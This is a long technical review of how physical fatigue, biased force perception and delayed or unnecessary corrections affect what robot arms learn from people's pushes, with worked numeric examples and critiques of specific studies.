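Hard, repeated effort weakens muscles quickly. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the effects of physical fatigue on effort-based choice*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2020) had people squeeze a handle for four seconds at a time at 64% of their maximum force. During the first set of squeezes, the average force fell by about 8% of the maximum. A person who had lost that much strength could still push a robot with 10 N.

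Fatigue also makes a light force harder to hold steady. *Acute effects of isotonic eccentric exercise on the neuromuscular function* tested people's thigh muscles after exercise that lengthened them under load. The coefficient of variation of a steady force rose by 14.7% and returned to normal a day later. If arm muscles behave similarly, a coefficient of 0.05 would rise to about 0.057, and the number of force levels a robot could tell apart in the earlier example would fall from 31 to 28. *Myoelectrical Manifestation of Fatigue Less Prominent in Patients with Cancer Related Fatigue* found that variation kept growing from moderate to severe fatigue, so a long, hard task could reduce the number by more than three.

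A strength test may miss this change. In the foot experiment described earlier, Darendeli and Enoka found that a brief stronger effort made later forces less steady, but people's maximum torque was about the same at the end of the session (26.6 Nm) as at the start (26.5 Nm).

Tired muscles don't always make a movement worse, however. In *The Effects of Varying Intensities of Unilateral Handgrip Fatigue on Bilateral Movement*, Knorz, Andrushko and colleagues (2025) had 30 people squeeze a handle 270 times in nine minutes. The harder versions of the task weakened their grip, but afterwards they were just as good at hitting virtual balls with a robot's handles. The squeezing mainly tired the forearm, so the result doesn't show what happens when the shoulder and elbow muscles that push a robot are tired.

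### Why the same force feels larger

Müller, Milton and colleagues (2026), in *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions*, asked 41 people to squeeze a handle at 30%, 39% or 48% of their maximum force and rate how hard each squeeze felt. The ratings for the same force rose as exertion accumulated. The model that fitted them best was

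$$\text{perceived effort} = (\gamma + F) \times E$$

where $E$ is the force exerted, $\gamma$ is the person's sensitivity to effort and $F$ is their fatigue. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $F$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the same squeeze feels 27% harder. Part of $F$ rises with exertion and falls during rest. The other part also rises with exertion, but a few seconds of rest don't reduce it.

Rating how hard a squeeze feels is different from judging how much force it produces. Researchers often test the second ability by contralateral matching, in which a person holds a set force with one arm while watching a display, then matches it with the other arm without a display. Goodall, St Clair Gibson and colleagues (2013) write in *Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Attenuates the Perception of Force Output Production* that the fresh arm usually presses harder and harder as the first arm tires, although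 the first arm's true force stays the same. If the fresh arm matches a tired arm's 20 N with 26 N, a person who pushed a robot with the tired arm until it felt like a fresh 20 N push would stop at about 15 N.

One explanation is that people judge force by the size of the command the brain sends to the muscle. A tired muscle needs a stronger command to produce the same force, so the force feels larger. A competing explanation is that people mainly sense tension through receptors in the muscles and tendons.

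Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of pinch force sense after short-term fatigue*, tried to isolate the sense of tension by having people produce a target force and then reproduce it with the same hand. Twenty people pinched a sensor as hard as they could until their force had halved, which took about half a minute. They then pinched at 10% of their maximum, about 6 N on average, while watching a display, closed their eyes, relaxed and tried to repeat the force.

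| Time of test | Average size of error |
|---|---|
| Before fatigue | 0.68 N |
| Immediately after | 1.22 N |
| 10 seconds after | 0.83 N |
| 30 seconds after | 0.76 N |
| 60 seconds after | 0.76 N |

Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy recovered fully within 60 seconds, because the 60-second test was the first with a significantly smaller error than the test immediately after fatigue. Most of the recovery had happened by 10 seconds. People's errors didn't become more variable from one attempt to the next. On average, people pressed too hard by 0.32 N before fatigue and by 0.80 N immediately after it.

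According to Li and colleagues, such brief fatigue affects the muscle but not the sense of the command, so the larger error must come from the sense of tension. They took the premise about fatigue from earlier research and didn't measure the command. Another possible explanation is that the muscle recovered a little between the target and the copy. The same command would then have produced more force the second time, and people judging by the command would have pressed too hard.

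The two senses probably both contribute. In *The fatigue conundrum*, Kuppuswamy (2017) argues that perceived effort combines the command with feedback from the muscles. Goodall and colleagues' own experiment also shows that perceived effort can rise without accuracy getting worse. After 15 minutes of intermittent pinching, 13 people rated the effort of the exercised hand higher, at 11.3 instead of 9.1 on a scale from 6 to 20, but its force error didn't change significantly.

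It is hard to predict whether a tired person will push a robot too hard or too softly. Contralateral matching suggests that they will push too softly, but in the same-hand test, people pushed too hard. That error was small and brief, and it followed an all-out effort that few corrections would require.

### Less willingness to exert effort

Hogan and colleagues studied how fatigue changes people's choices about future effort. Participants chose between a guaranteed moderate squeeze of a handle and a gamble with equal chances of a hard squeeze or none. They made 170 choices while rested, then squeezed the handle until they failed at least three-quarters of their attempts in a set. After that, they alternated between making more choices and doing further sets of squeezes. To give the choices real consequences, the experimenters picked ten of them at random for each person to carry out at the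 end.

The researchers modelled the cost of an effort $x$ as

$$\text{cost} = x^{\rho}$$

A $\rho$ above 1 means that the cost rises faster than the effort. The average was 1.39 at rest and rose by 0.49 with fatigue (p = 0.02), so doubling the effort multiplied its cost by about 2.6 in rested people and 3.7 in tired ones. The effect on choices was moderate. On the study's effort scale, a rested person with the average $\rho$ would accept a guaranteed squeeze of up to 49 units, and a tired one up to 55, to avoid an equal chance of 80 units or nothing.

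Hogan and colleagues tested 30 people but excluded ten, either because they hadn't learned the effort scale well enough or because their choices looked extreme or random. Five of the remaining 20 shifted in the opposite direction. The control experiments are further evidence that fatigue caused the average change. Nine people who repeated the choices without the exhausting squeezes showed no significant shift. In a separate group of 17 people, hard squeezes raised $\rho$, and it stayed higher after they rested for two minutes and returned to light squeezes.

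Brain scans showed that activity in the right anterior insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body, varied with how burdensome the chosen effort was when people were tired, but not when they were rested. Activity in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, fell with fatigue, and $\rho$ rose more in people whose premotor activity fell less. Hogan and colleagues suggest that effort feels especially burdensome when the brain's motor commands haven't adjusted to weaker muscles.

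This experiment doesn't show how much the effort cost $\lambda$ rises. Participants weren't rewarded for effort, and multiplying the cost of every squeeze by the same factor wouldn't change which of two squeezes has the lower cost. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the robot's problem because its 36 participants weighed effort against rewards. They could squeeze a handle for 6 to 10 credits or rest for one credit. When they rarely had to carry out their choices, they chose to squeeze at least 95% of the time. When they had to carry out every choice, they increasingly preferred to rest. In the best-fitting model, the cost of a squeeze grew with the square of the effort, as it does in the robot's score, and fatigue raised the multiplier on the squared effort.

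A smaller pilot study, *The Impact of Cognitive and Physical Effort Exertion on Physical Effort Decisions*, also found that people gave more weight to effort after physical exertion. But in *Worth the work?*, two monkeys became less sensitive to effort as each session went on.

### How a robot misreads a tired person

Suppose a robot arm with a stiffness of 240 N/m carries each cup 5 cm too high and starts every task with the same preference weights. In the first hour of a shift, a person corrects it with a 12 N push. In the third hour, the person wants the cup just as low but pushes with only 7 N and accepts the remaining error. Each newton of push raises the preference weight on keeping the cup low by 0.02.

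| | First hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 12 N | 7 N |
| Distance the cup moves down | 5.0 cm | 2.9 cm |
| Error the person leaves | None | 2.1 cm |
| Change in weight | +0.24 | +0.14 |

As explained earlier, the best correction is inversely proportional to the effort cost $\lambda$, so a 71% rise in $\lambda$ would explain the whole drop from 12 N to 7 N. A robot that assumes a fixed $\lambda$, or that uses Bajcsy and colleagues' simplified rule, would conclude that the person cared 42% less about the cup's height.

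The weaker push still moves the weight in the right direction, but the person needs more pushes to teach the robot the same thing, and these will tire them further.

Under admittance control, a tired person can also push more gently for longer. With a damping of 80 N·s/m, they can move the cup 5 cm by pushing with 12 N for a third of a second or with 7 N for a little under 0.6 seconds. Force added up over time is 4 N·s for both pushes, so a robot that uses this total would learn the same amount from each, while one that uses only the peak force would learn less from the gentler push.

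If the person doesn't push, the simplified rule leaves the weights unchanged, but a robot that treats inaction as evidence may conclude that the person is satisfied. Suppose correcting the cup is worth 3 points to someone who minds its height and nothing to someone who doesn't, and the effort of pushing subtracts 1 point. Under the exponential model described earlier, the first person leaves the cup alone 12% of the time and the second 73%. A robot that starts with a 50% probability that the person minds would lower it to 14% after one uncorrected cup. If fatigue has raised the effort of pushing to 3 points, the person who minds leaves the cup alone half the time, so the robot should lower the probability only to 34%.

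Fatigue can also delay a correction. Suppose the cup rises 1 cm per second above the height a person wants, and the person steps in once the error in centimetres exceeds the cost of effort in points. If fatigue raises that cost from 3 to 5 points, the person steps in two seconds later. A robot that learns from the timing of corrections could mistake the delay for tolerance of the error.

A gradual decline in force can have causes other than fatigue. The person may have learned that a lighter push is enough, or changed their mind about the height. A robot that records only force can't distinguish these causes from fatigue. People also miss errors for reasons unrelated to fatigue.

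The 12 N and 7 N figures are illustrative. None of the fatigue studies described here measured how a robot's preference weights changed over a working shift. Bajcsy and colleagues' user study did measure learning from pushes, but it involved only 12 attempts per person. The size of the drift in practice, and how much of it a normal break would remove, are therefore uncertain.

### Robots that adapt to fatigue

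*Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation* (Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues, 2017) notes that most earlier methods for human–robot cooperation assumed that a person's endurance stays constant. It describes a robot that helps a person saw wood or polish a surface. The robot first follows the person and learns the motion, while muscle sensors estimate the person's fatigue. When fatigue reaches a set threshold, the robot stops learning and takes over the hard physical work. The person still does what the robot can't do alone, such as steadying their end of the saw or choosing where to polish.

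Their fatigue index $V$ runs from 0 to 1 and follows the rule

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \begin{cases} (1 - V)\,A/C & \text{while the muscle works} \\ -V\,R/C & \text{while it rests} \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the muscle's activity as a share of its maximum, $C$ is its capacity to resist fatigue and $R$ sets the rate of recovery. To find $C$, the researchers time how long a person can sustain a set level of activity. For someone who can sustain 20% for ten minutes, $C$ is about 24 seconds. Working steadily at that level, they would reach an index of 0.5 after about 84 seconds. At the recovery rate that Peternel and colleagues chose, the index would then halve with every 34 seconds of rest.

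After a three-minute break, the index would be close to zero even if the person had been working for hours. This conflicts with the finding by Müller and colleagues that part of fatigue doesn't fade during short rests. The index may work well for deciding when a robot should take over a saw, but it could underestimate how reluctant someone is to correct a robot late in a shift. Stopping the learning at a threshold prevents the robot from learning from pushes made when the person is most tired, but the robot still retains what it learned as the pushes weakened before that point.

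*A selective muscle fatigue management approach to ergonomic human-robot co-manipulation* (Peternel, Fang and colleagues, 2019) presents a later version that estimates fatigue separately for individual muscles. This could matter for preference learning because different pushes use different muscles. In the arm posture described earlier, pressing down requires torque at the elbow, but pushing forward doesn't. If only the elbow muscles were tired, a person might correct the cup's height more weakly but its distance as firmly as before. The robot could then wrongly infer that only their preference about height had changed.

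Other systems change the task instead of the force. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reviews planners that give demanding jobs to the robot when a person's estimated fatigue passes a limit, and return them once the person recovers. In *Adaptive Robot Mediated Upper Limb Training Using Electromyogram Based Muscle Fatigue Indicators* (2020), Thacham-Poyil, Steuber and Amirabdollahian adjusted the difficulty of a rehabilitation exercise based on muscle signals, which let people train for longer.

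More help can make people less attentive. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) describes a polishing experiment in which a high level of assistance helped people recover from fatigue but made them less aware of what was happening. Less attentive people may miss errors they would otherwise have corrected, so when a robot takes over the work, fewer pushes don't necessarily mean greater satisfaction.

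A wearable robot that helps bend the elbow comes closest to resolving the ambiguity. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability*, designed it to distinguish a person who wants a different path from one who can't produce enough torque. The robot treats persistent pushing against the planned path as evidence of a new intention, and a mismatch between muscle activity and torque as evidence of changed capability. It weights the two explanations using a number between 0 and 1, with higher values favouring a new intention.

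Nine people reached for targets at three heights, sometimes with a weight on the wrist, and the robot had to infer which height they wanted. Higher scores favoured a change in the path the person wanted, and lower scores favoured a change in their capability. The score averaged 0.49 for the middle target without a weight, rose to 0.62 for the high target, and fell to 0.38 when a light weight was added at the middle height. It didn't separate the two explanations perfectly. With a heavy weight and a low target, it averaged 0.44, which favoured changed capability even though the person also wanted a different path.

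Li and colleagues then had the same people carry a cup before and after a tiring weight-lifting exercise. Tracking error increased after the exercise, and the increase was statistically significant. The robot's estimate of their available torque also fell by 8 to 11 Nm, and it gave slightly more help, but neither of these changes was significant. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the robot can detect fatigue reliably.

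Even a reliable version would detect weakness better than reluctance. If someone pushes with 7 N because they don't feel like pushing with 12 N, their muscle activity will match the smaller force, so the robot will find no mismatch. An index of accumulated past effort, like the one Peternel and colleagues use, could help detect reluctance, but designers would first have to measure how strongly it predicts each person's reluctance to push harder.

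## When people step in and when they let an error pass

A person might leave a robot's error alone because they are tired, haven't noticed it, expect the robot to correct it, or don't mind it. A robot using the simplified rule described earlier learns nothing from such moments. With other methods, the robot treats an uncorrected motion as approved. This gives it much more to learn from, because people touch it only occasionally, but people will not actually have approved of some of those motions.

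### What an uncorrected motion shows

Many methods assume that people put up with errors below some threshold and step in above it. Wang adapts one such model, by Korkmaz and Bıyık, as a comparison for new methods. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{step in}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $s$ is how far the robot's motion falls short of what the person wants, $c$ is the threshold, and $\sigma$ is how much the person's judgement varies from one occasion to the next. The function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. The table shows the probabilities for a person with a threshold of 3 cm and a $\sigma$ of 1 cm.

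| Cup too high by | Chance that the person steps in |
|---|---|
| 1 cm | 2% |
| 3 cm | 50% |
| 5 cm | 98% |

If this person leaves the cup alone, the robot can almost rule out an error of 5 cm, but it learns very little about an error of 1 cm. It can infer that the height is tolerable, but if it treated that height as ideal, it could keep carrying the cup 2 cm too high and the person would rarely correct it.

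The robot also needs a value for the threshold at which a person steps in. Existing methods use one value for everybody, or one for each person or task. None of them allows for the possibility that a person's threshold depends on how reliable the robot has usually been. *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, published in 2021, avoids having to guess the threshold by asking the teacher to also rate the parts of a motion that they don't correct, but this is more work for the teacher.

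### Supervising a good robot and a poor one

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested whether a robot's success rate affects how people correct it. Sixty people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. The arm planned motions that would succeed 25% of the time for half of the participants and 75% of the time for the other half. Half of the planned failures ended at a hole of the wrong colour, and half missed the holes. Participants could take hold of the arm at any time, and it followed their hand under admittance control.

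The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the robot followed motions fixed in advance, and everyone received the full bonus. The researchers also varied the style of motion. A direct motion took a short, efficient path, a legible one exaggerated its early movement to show where it was going, and an illegible one first headed towards the wrong places. The two levels of success and three styles made six groups of ten people.

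The published results suggest the opposite of what Wang and colleagues expected. They had expected people to trust the good robot, and so to correct it later and miss more of its errors. They had also expected people to make more unnecessary corrections to the poor robot.

| Measure | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections, as share of planned failures | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Unnecessary corrections, as share of planned successes | 2.0% | 9.8% |
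| Path remaining at first correction, direct motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path remaining at first correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

The differences in missed corrections (p < 0.0001), unnecessary corrections (p = 0.017) and timing were all statistically significant. The style of motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether to step in.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that people hold a capable robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, but give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. The timing results fit this explanation, but unnecessary corrections may account for part of the difference in timing. These made up about a quarter of corrections to the good robot and less than 1% of those to the poor one. Someone who wrongly expects a failure has to act before it is clear that the robot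 was right, so unnecessary corrections probably made the average correction to the good robot earlier.

However, the rates for missed corrections conflict with other numbers in the same paper. Thirty people supervised the poor robot, so it had 1,440 planned failures. If people missed 11.3% of them, they corrected about 1,278 failures, and they also corrected about 10 successes. The paper's table shows over a hundred more corrections than that.

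| Number of corrections | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Counted in the paper | 1,411 | 539 |
| Implied by the published rates | 1,287 | 608 |
| Implied if the two missed-correction rates are swapped | 1,409 | 567 |

The paper also reports the share of uncorrected attempts that were planned failures, which it gives as 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one. However, the paper's other published rates imply about 26% and 1%. Swapping the two robots' missed-correction rates gives about 8% for the poor robot and 4% for the good one, which is close to the published shares with the robots reversed. The most likely explanation is that the paper reversed the labels for both measures, and that people actually missed about 3% of the poor robot's failures and 11% of the good robot's.

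In the published results, people acted more readily with the good robot, so they missed fewer errors but made more unnecessary corrections. If the labels were reversed, people made more mistakes of both kinds with the good robot. The missed errors would then support the original prediction about trust, but the unnecessary corrections would still contradict it. The finding about unnecessary corrections is more certain, because the good robot had only 480 planned failures and people corrected it 539 times, so at least 59 of those corrections must have been unnecessary.

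Whichever labels are right, participants were at least eight times as likely to leave a planned success uncorrected as a planned failure, so leaving the robot alone was good evidence that it was doing well. But a shape over the wrong hole is an obvious error, and participants expected to be paid for catching it. A cup carried slightly too high is neither obvious nor serious, and people probably let many more such errors pass.

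Wang and colleagues consider missed corrections more harmful than unnecessary ones. A person who needlessly takes over still guides the shape to the right hole, whereas a missed correction can teach the robot that a failure was a success. This holds for a robot that learns from where the correction ends, but under the rule Bajcsy and colleagues use, a needless push on a cup at the right height would worsen the preference weights.

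Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small for its six groups. They also treated each correction as independent when they analysed timing and effort, although each person contributed about 32. If a tenth of the variation in timing came from lasting differences between people, the 1,950 corrections would carry about as much information as 470 independent ones. The researchers avoided this problem for the missed and unnecessary rates by calculating them per person, but these rates varied widely between people. For the good robot, the standard deviation of the unnecessary rate was 17 percentage points around an average of 9.8%, so a few people probably made most of those corrections. People also missed more errors in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.01).

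### Whether more effort means more precision

Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people weigh a better result against the effort of pushing. If they do, corrections that take more effort should tend to be more precise. Wang and colleagues measured effort as the total torque people applied over the first correction of each attempt. They measured precision by how close the gripper was to the correct position and orientation when the person let go. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if more effortful corrections were always more precise and 0 if there were no tendency either way.

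| Style of motion | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Illegible | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legible | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Wang and colleagues take these figures as support for the assumed trade-off because all six are positive, but the support is weak. Even a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in rank, and only the two largest values would differ significantly from zero in a standard test. With the poor robot, the correlation was significantly weaker for legible motion than for direct motion (p = 0.0075), but this was one of 11 comparisons and could be due to chance.

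A correlation across many people and starting points is also an indirect test of a trade-off between effort and precision. Someone who takes hold of the arm far from the right hole has to move it farther, which takes more effort however carefully they place the shape. Showing a trade-off would require making the arm harder to push and checking whether the same people then settled for less precise results. Until someone does this, there is little reason for a robot to treat a more effortful correction as more precise.

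### Late corrections and corrections to nothing

*Ergodic Imitation with Corrections* (Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons, 2025) measured how long people wait before correcting a robot. Eight people corrected a robot arm that put a peg in a hole, poured foam balls from a cup, or drew a square on a whiteboard and erased it. Some motions had no errors. Others took a needlessly long route, failed at the task, or hit something or came too close to the participant. Before each task, participants saw the correct motion once, then saw every version eight times in random order.

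People typically pushed the robot 2 to 4 seconds after the error began, and tended to react sooner to a collision or other safety error than to a failed task. Seeing and reacting take only about 0.2 seconds, so most of the delay must have another cause. The researchers measured the delay from when the motion first departed from the correct one, perhaps before anyone could have noticed. Once people noticed, they may have waited to see whether the departure grew.

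The delay between an error and a push makes it harder to tell what the person is correcting. In 2 to 4 seconds, an arm moving at 10 cm per second travels 20 to 40 cm, so the push may come well past the place where the error began. The delay also makes it unclear how large an error the person tolerates. If a cup rises 2 cm per second and the person pushes after 3 seconds, they may tolerate an error of 6 cm, or they may tolerate 2 cm and have taken 2 seconds to notice and respond.

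Participants also pushed the arm when its motion had no errors. They spent about as long correcting these motions as faulty ones, and sometimes pushed harder than on motions that would have failed. The arm had a stiffness of 300 N/m, so larger departures from the right path should have needed more force to correct, and error-free motions should have had the weakest pushes.

Pang and colleagues suggest that participants had come to expect errors and didn't trust the robot to avoid them. They had good reason, because the researchers had told them what kinds of errors to expect, and at least three-quarters of the motions in each task contained one. Yet the poorly performing robot in Wang and colleagues' study failed just as often, and people made hardly any unnecessary corrections to it. The two findings may be compatible, because Pang and colleagues report how long and how hard people pushed,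 not how many of the error-free motions they corrected. It may also be easier to recognise a correct hole by its colour than a correct pouring motion after seeing it once.

A firm push on a correct motion is a serious problem for a robot that treats force as a measure of preference. The robot can't discount the push as weak, and under a model in which people step in only when an error exceeds a threshold, the push would count as proof of a large error.

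Even when people step in for a reason, their correction may not be much better than what the robot was doing. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot by remote control and tended to take over when its progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with 50% by chance. Remote control is clumsier than moving the arm by hand, so these figures may understate how well people correct a real robot.

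### Using the motion before the push

The delay has a possible use. If the error began seconds before the push, the robot has just recorded an example of what the person didn't want. Pang and colleagues built this into a method called ergodic imitation, which describes a task by how much time the robot should spend in each position or at each angle. The robot combines its examples into a target:

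$$\phi = \sum_j w_j\, c_j$$

Here $c_j$ describes how example $j$ divides its time, and $w_j$ is that example's weight. Demonstrations and corrected motions have positive weights. The motion before the push has a negative weight, which steers the robot away from whatever that motion did most.

Suppose a robot has one demonstration of carrying a cup and receives one correction. The demonstration and the corrected motion each have a weight of 1, and the motion before the correction has a weight of −0.5. Each weight is then divided by the total of all three.

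| Cup angle | Demonstration | Before the push | Corrected motion | Target without the negative example | Target with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 40% | 20% | 80% | 60% | 73% |
| Slightly tilted | 30% | 30% | 20% | 25% | 23% |
| Strongly tilted | 30% | 50% | 0% | 15% | 3% |

The negative example removes almost all the strong tilt from the target, although the demonstration included a good deal of it. The real method describes the distribution with a series of waves instead of three categories, but it combines the examples the same way.

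Pang and colleagues compared three versions. The first learned only from the corrected motion. The second also used the motion before the push as a negative example. The third added the next 1.5 seconds of the robot's plan, on the assumption that people sometimes push because they expect an error. Each robot learned from a total of five examples, with varying mixes of demonstrations and corrections, and then repeated the task 20 times.

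With five demonstrations and no corrections, the robot carried the cup more than 20 degrees from upright. Replacing four of the demonstrations with corrections reduced the error by over 30% when the robot used only the corrected motions, and by nearly 50% when it also used negative examples. With negative examples, it hardly mattered how many of the five examples were corrections. In a second task, wiping a whiteboard, using four corrections with the robot's plan as a negative example roughly halved the area left uncleaned. This was only slightly better than using the corrected motions alone.

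This experiment tested the learning method, not how well ordinary users correct a robot. The researchers gave the demonstrations themselves and describe no separate group of participants. Corrections also came only when the cup spilled or the robot had left part of the board dirty, so the motion before them was bad. In everyday use, much of the motion before a correction may be good. If a robot carries a cup correctly for five seconds, then tilts it, and the person pushes three seconds later, the eight-second negative example includes five seconds of good motion. If the correction was unnecessary, all eight seconds were good.

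Wang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite: giving the robot's earlier motion less weight and relying more on the correction itself. In their study, people let a robot that performed poorly go almost to the end of its path before stepping in. Both recommendations could work if the robot used only the last few seconds before a push as a negative example, but Pang and colleagues didn't compare different lengths of motion before the push.

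The eight participants in the first experiment also corrected a robot that updated its motion as they pushed. They spent less time correcting it than correcting the robot that didn't learn. The time fell from the third attempt onwards in every task except the peg task, where it stayed about the same.

### Timing as evidence about the goal

The two 2026 papers on correction timing mentioned earlier use the same recordings of the shape-placing task, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. The recordings cover 120 people, twice as many as the 2025 paper reports.

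In the February paper, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict when a person would step in. It used seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the right hole and whether its movement was consistent. This network predicted interventions better than one that used only path efficiency, the quantity used in the usual exponential model. Removing any one feature made little difference, and removing the distance to the goal improved the predictions. People seem to respond more to how the arm is moving than to how far it still has to go.

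The robot can then reason backwards. For every possible goal, it asks how likely a person with that goal would have been to step in at that moment, and combines the answer with evidence from the push:

$$P(\text{goal}) \propto P(\text{timing} \mid \text{goal})^{0.8} \times P(\text{push} \mid \text{goal})^{0.2}$$

Wang and colleagues chose the exponents that gave the best results on their data, and these give timing most of the influence. Suppose the start of a push makes the red hole 1.5 times as likely as the blue one, and the timing is three times as likely if the person wants red. The push alone gives red a probability of 60%. Adding the timing with these exponents raises it to 72%.

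Timing improved the estimate when the robot knew only where the person took hold of the gripper and how they began to move it. A robot could therefore use timing to start helping before the person finished the correction. But the benefit disappeared when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the path. By then the gripper was usually near the right hole, and adding timing made the estimate worse than using the hand's position and movement alone.

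This is a large exception because about three-quarters of the roughly 3,600 corrections came in the last tenth of the path. Timing was useful mainly for the 876 that came earlier.

Timing also didn't help the robot work out exactly where a shape would fit. People usually released the gripper very close to the hole, so the release point alone gave the robot nearly all the information it needed. Wang and colleagues think timing might add more in tasks where the end of a correction is less informative. Carrying coffee may be such a task, because the place where the person lets go of the arm doesn't show how high they want the cup during the rest of the trip, but nobody has tested this with their method.

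The November paper uses the 876 earlier corrections to test the two kinds of comparison in Wang's method separately. One compares the corrected motion with the original plan, and the other compares moments before the push with each other.

Wang tried an alternative in which the person's opinion in the moments before the push rises while the robot seems to be making progress and then drops, instead of falling steadily. The table compares how well the methods infer the goal and predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. Lower numbers are better for both.

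| Source of comparisons | Error in inferred goal | Error in predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected motion and original plan, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before the push, steady fall | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before the push, peak then drop | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The correction itself was the better guide to the person's goal, although the steady-fall method also inferred the goal fairly well. The motion before the correction was more useful for predicting when the person would act. Using both sources worked well on both tasks, but not significantly better than the best single source on either. The combined method worked about as well for people whose corrections it hadn't learned from.

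Wang also shuffled the order of the robot's estimates of how good each moment was. Five of the six methods, including the combined one, then predicted the person's timing less accurately, so the order of the moments mattered as well as their quality. The steady-fall idea also fits the delay that Pang and colleagues observed, because it assumes that people tolerate a worsening motion for some time before they act.

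Wang tested these predictions only on attempts in which the person stepped in, and gave the robot the true goal when it predicted the timing. The method therefore estimates how soon a correction will come if one is coming. When nobody corrects an attempt, the method doesn't show whether the person approved of the motion, missed the error or decided it wasn't worth a push.

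## How much information a push carries once the errors are combined

When a person does step in, the errors described so far all reach the robot in a single force reading. Along one direction, a simple model of that reading is

$$F_{\text{measured}} = g\,F_{\text{meant}} + o + \varepsilon$$

The gain $g$ and the offset $o$ are the systematic errors defined earlier. The noise $\varepsilon$ is a random error that varies from push to push and averages zero.

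| Term | Sources in the person | Sources in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Misjudged force, a tense arm, reluctance to push when tired | Wrong constant for converting motor current to torque |
| Offset | Misjudged force, dragging on a moving arm | Sensor drift, coffee missing from the arm's model |
| Noise | Random variation in muscle force and its control | Random sensor error |

Reluctance is an unusual error because the person means to push as weakly as they do. But when a tired person pushes with 7 N instead of 12 N, the effect on a robot's estimate of how much they care is the same as a gain of about 0.58.

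The model leaves out several effects. The size of the noise depends on the force, and *Effects of task and age on the magnitude and structure of force fluctuations* reports that older adults' force generally varies more relative to its size. The gain can also differ between directions, which changes a push's direction as well as its size. In one case, a stiff arm turned a 45-degree push into a 13-degree one. Some forces also come from neither the person nor the sensor. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review, describes contact forces as the clearest evidence of what a partner is about to do, but notes that a person's intent is hard to separate from disturbances in the environment.

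All three terms affect the preference weights, because under the rule that Losey and colleagues derive, a harder push changes the weights more. If each newton raises a weight by 0.02, a person who means to push with 10 N should raise it by 0.20. With a gain of 1.2 and an offset of 1 N, they push with 13 N and raise it by 0.26.

### Why repetition removes noise but not bias

Suppose a person means to make the same push $n$ times and the robot averages the readings. The average is still $g\,F_{\text{meant}} + o$ plus noise, but the variance of the noise (the square of its standard deviation, or SD) is divided by $n$. Averaging 25 pushes reduces a noise SD of 0.5 N to 0.1 N, but the person in the last example would still appear to want 13 N because averaging doesn't change $g$ or $o$.

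The rule adds up its updates instead of averaging them, so the total from an offset grows faster than the total from noise. Over 20 pushes, an offset of 3 N adds up to 60 N, while noise with an SD of 0.5 N per push adds up to a total with an SD of about 2.2 N. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that research on imperfect demonstrators often assumes their mistakes are temporary and will clear up with more data. That assumption is reasonable for noise but fails for a lasting offset.

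Real corrections have an advantage over repeated measurements because the person sees the result of each push before making the next. Suppose they push with 5 N for every centimetre the cup is too high, and each measured newton lowers the planned height by 0.1 cm. Without bias, every correction halves the error. A gain of 1.5 removes three-quarters of it each time, so the cup reaches the right height sooner. Only a gain above 4 would make each overshoot larger than the error before it. A constant downward offset of 3 N, however, makes the cup settle 0.6 cm too low, where the person's upward push exactly cancels the offset. Seeing the results helps only with the features that the person watches and corrects.

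### An illustrative example in bits

If the meant pushes and the errors both follow a normal distribution and the robot knows the gain, the information in one push is

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{variance of meant pushes}}{\text{variance of errors}}\right)$$

These numbers are invented to show the scale of the effect. Suppose the intended pushes have an SD of 5 N and the noise has an SD of 0.5 N, or 5% of a 10 N push. The ratio of variances is 100, so a push carries about 3.3 bits, enough to tell roughly ten levels apart. Now suppose each person also has a constant offset that the robot doesn't know, and that these offsets vary between people with an SD of 3 N. The push then carries about 0.94 bits, enough for about two levels. Twenty repeats of the push raise this only to 0.96 bits. If the robot learns the person's offset, it can subtract that offset and recover the full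 3.3 bits.

| SD of the unknown offset | One push | Twenty repeats |
|---|---|---|
| None, or offset known | 3.3 bits | 5.5 bits |
| 0.75 N | 2.5 bits | 2.7 bits |
| 1.5 N | 1.7 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 3 N | 0.94 bits | 0.96 bits |

The second row is close to the spread between people in the finger-pressing task (SD 0.76 N). Pushes on a robot are stronger, so the offsets may be larger, but nobody has measured their spread. Uncertainty about the gain has a similar effect. If the robot knows a person's gain only to within 20%, the error is about 3 N for a 15 N push and 1 N for a 5 N push.

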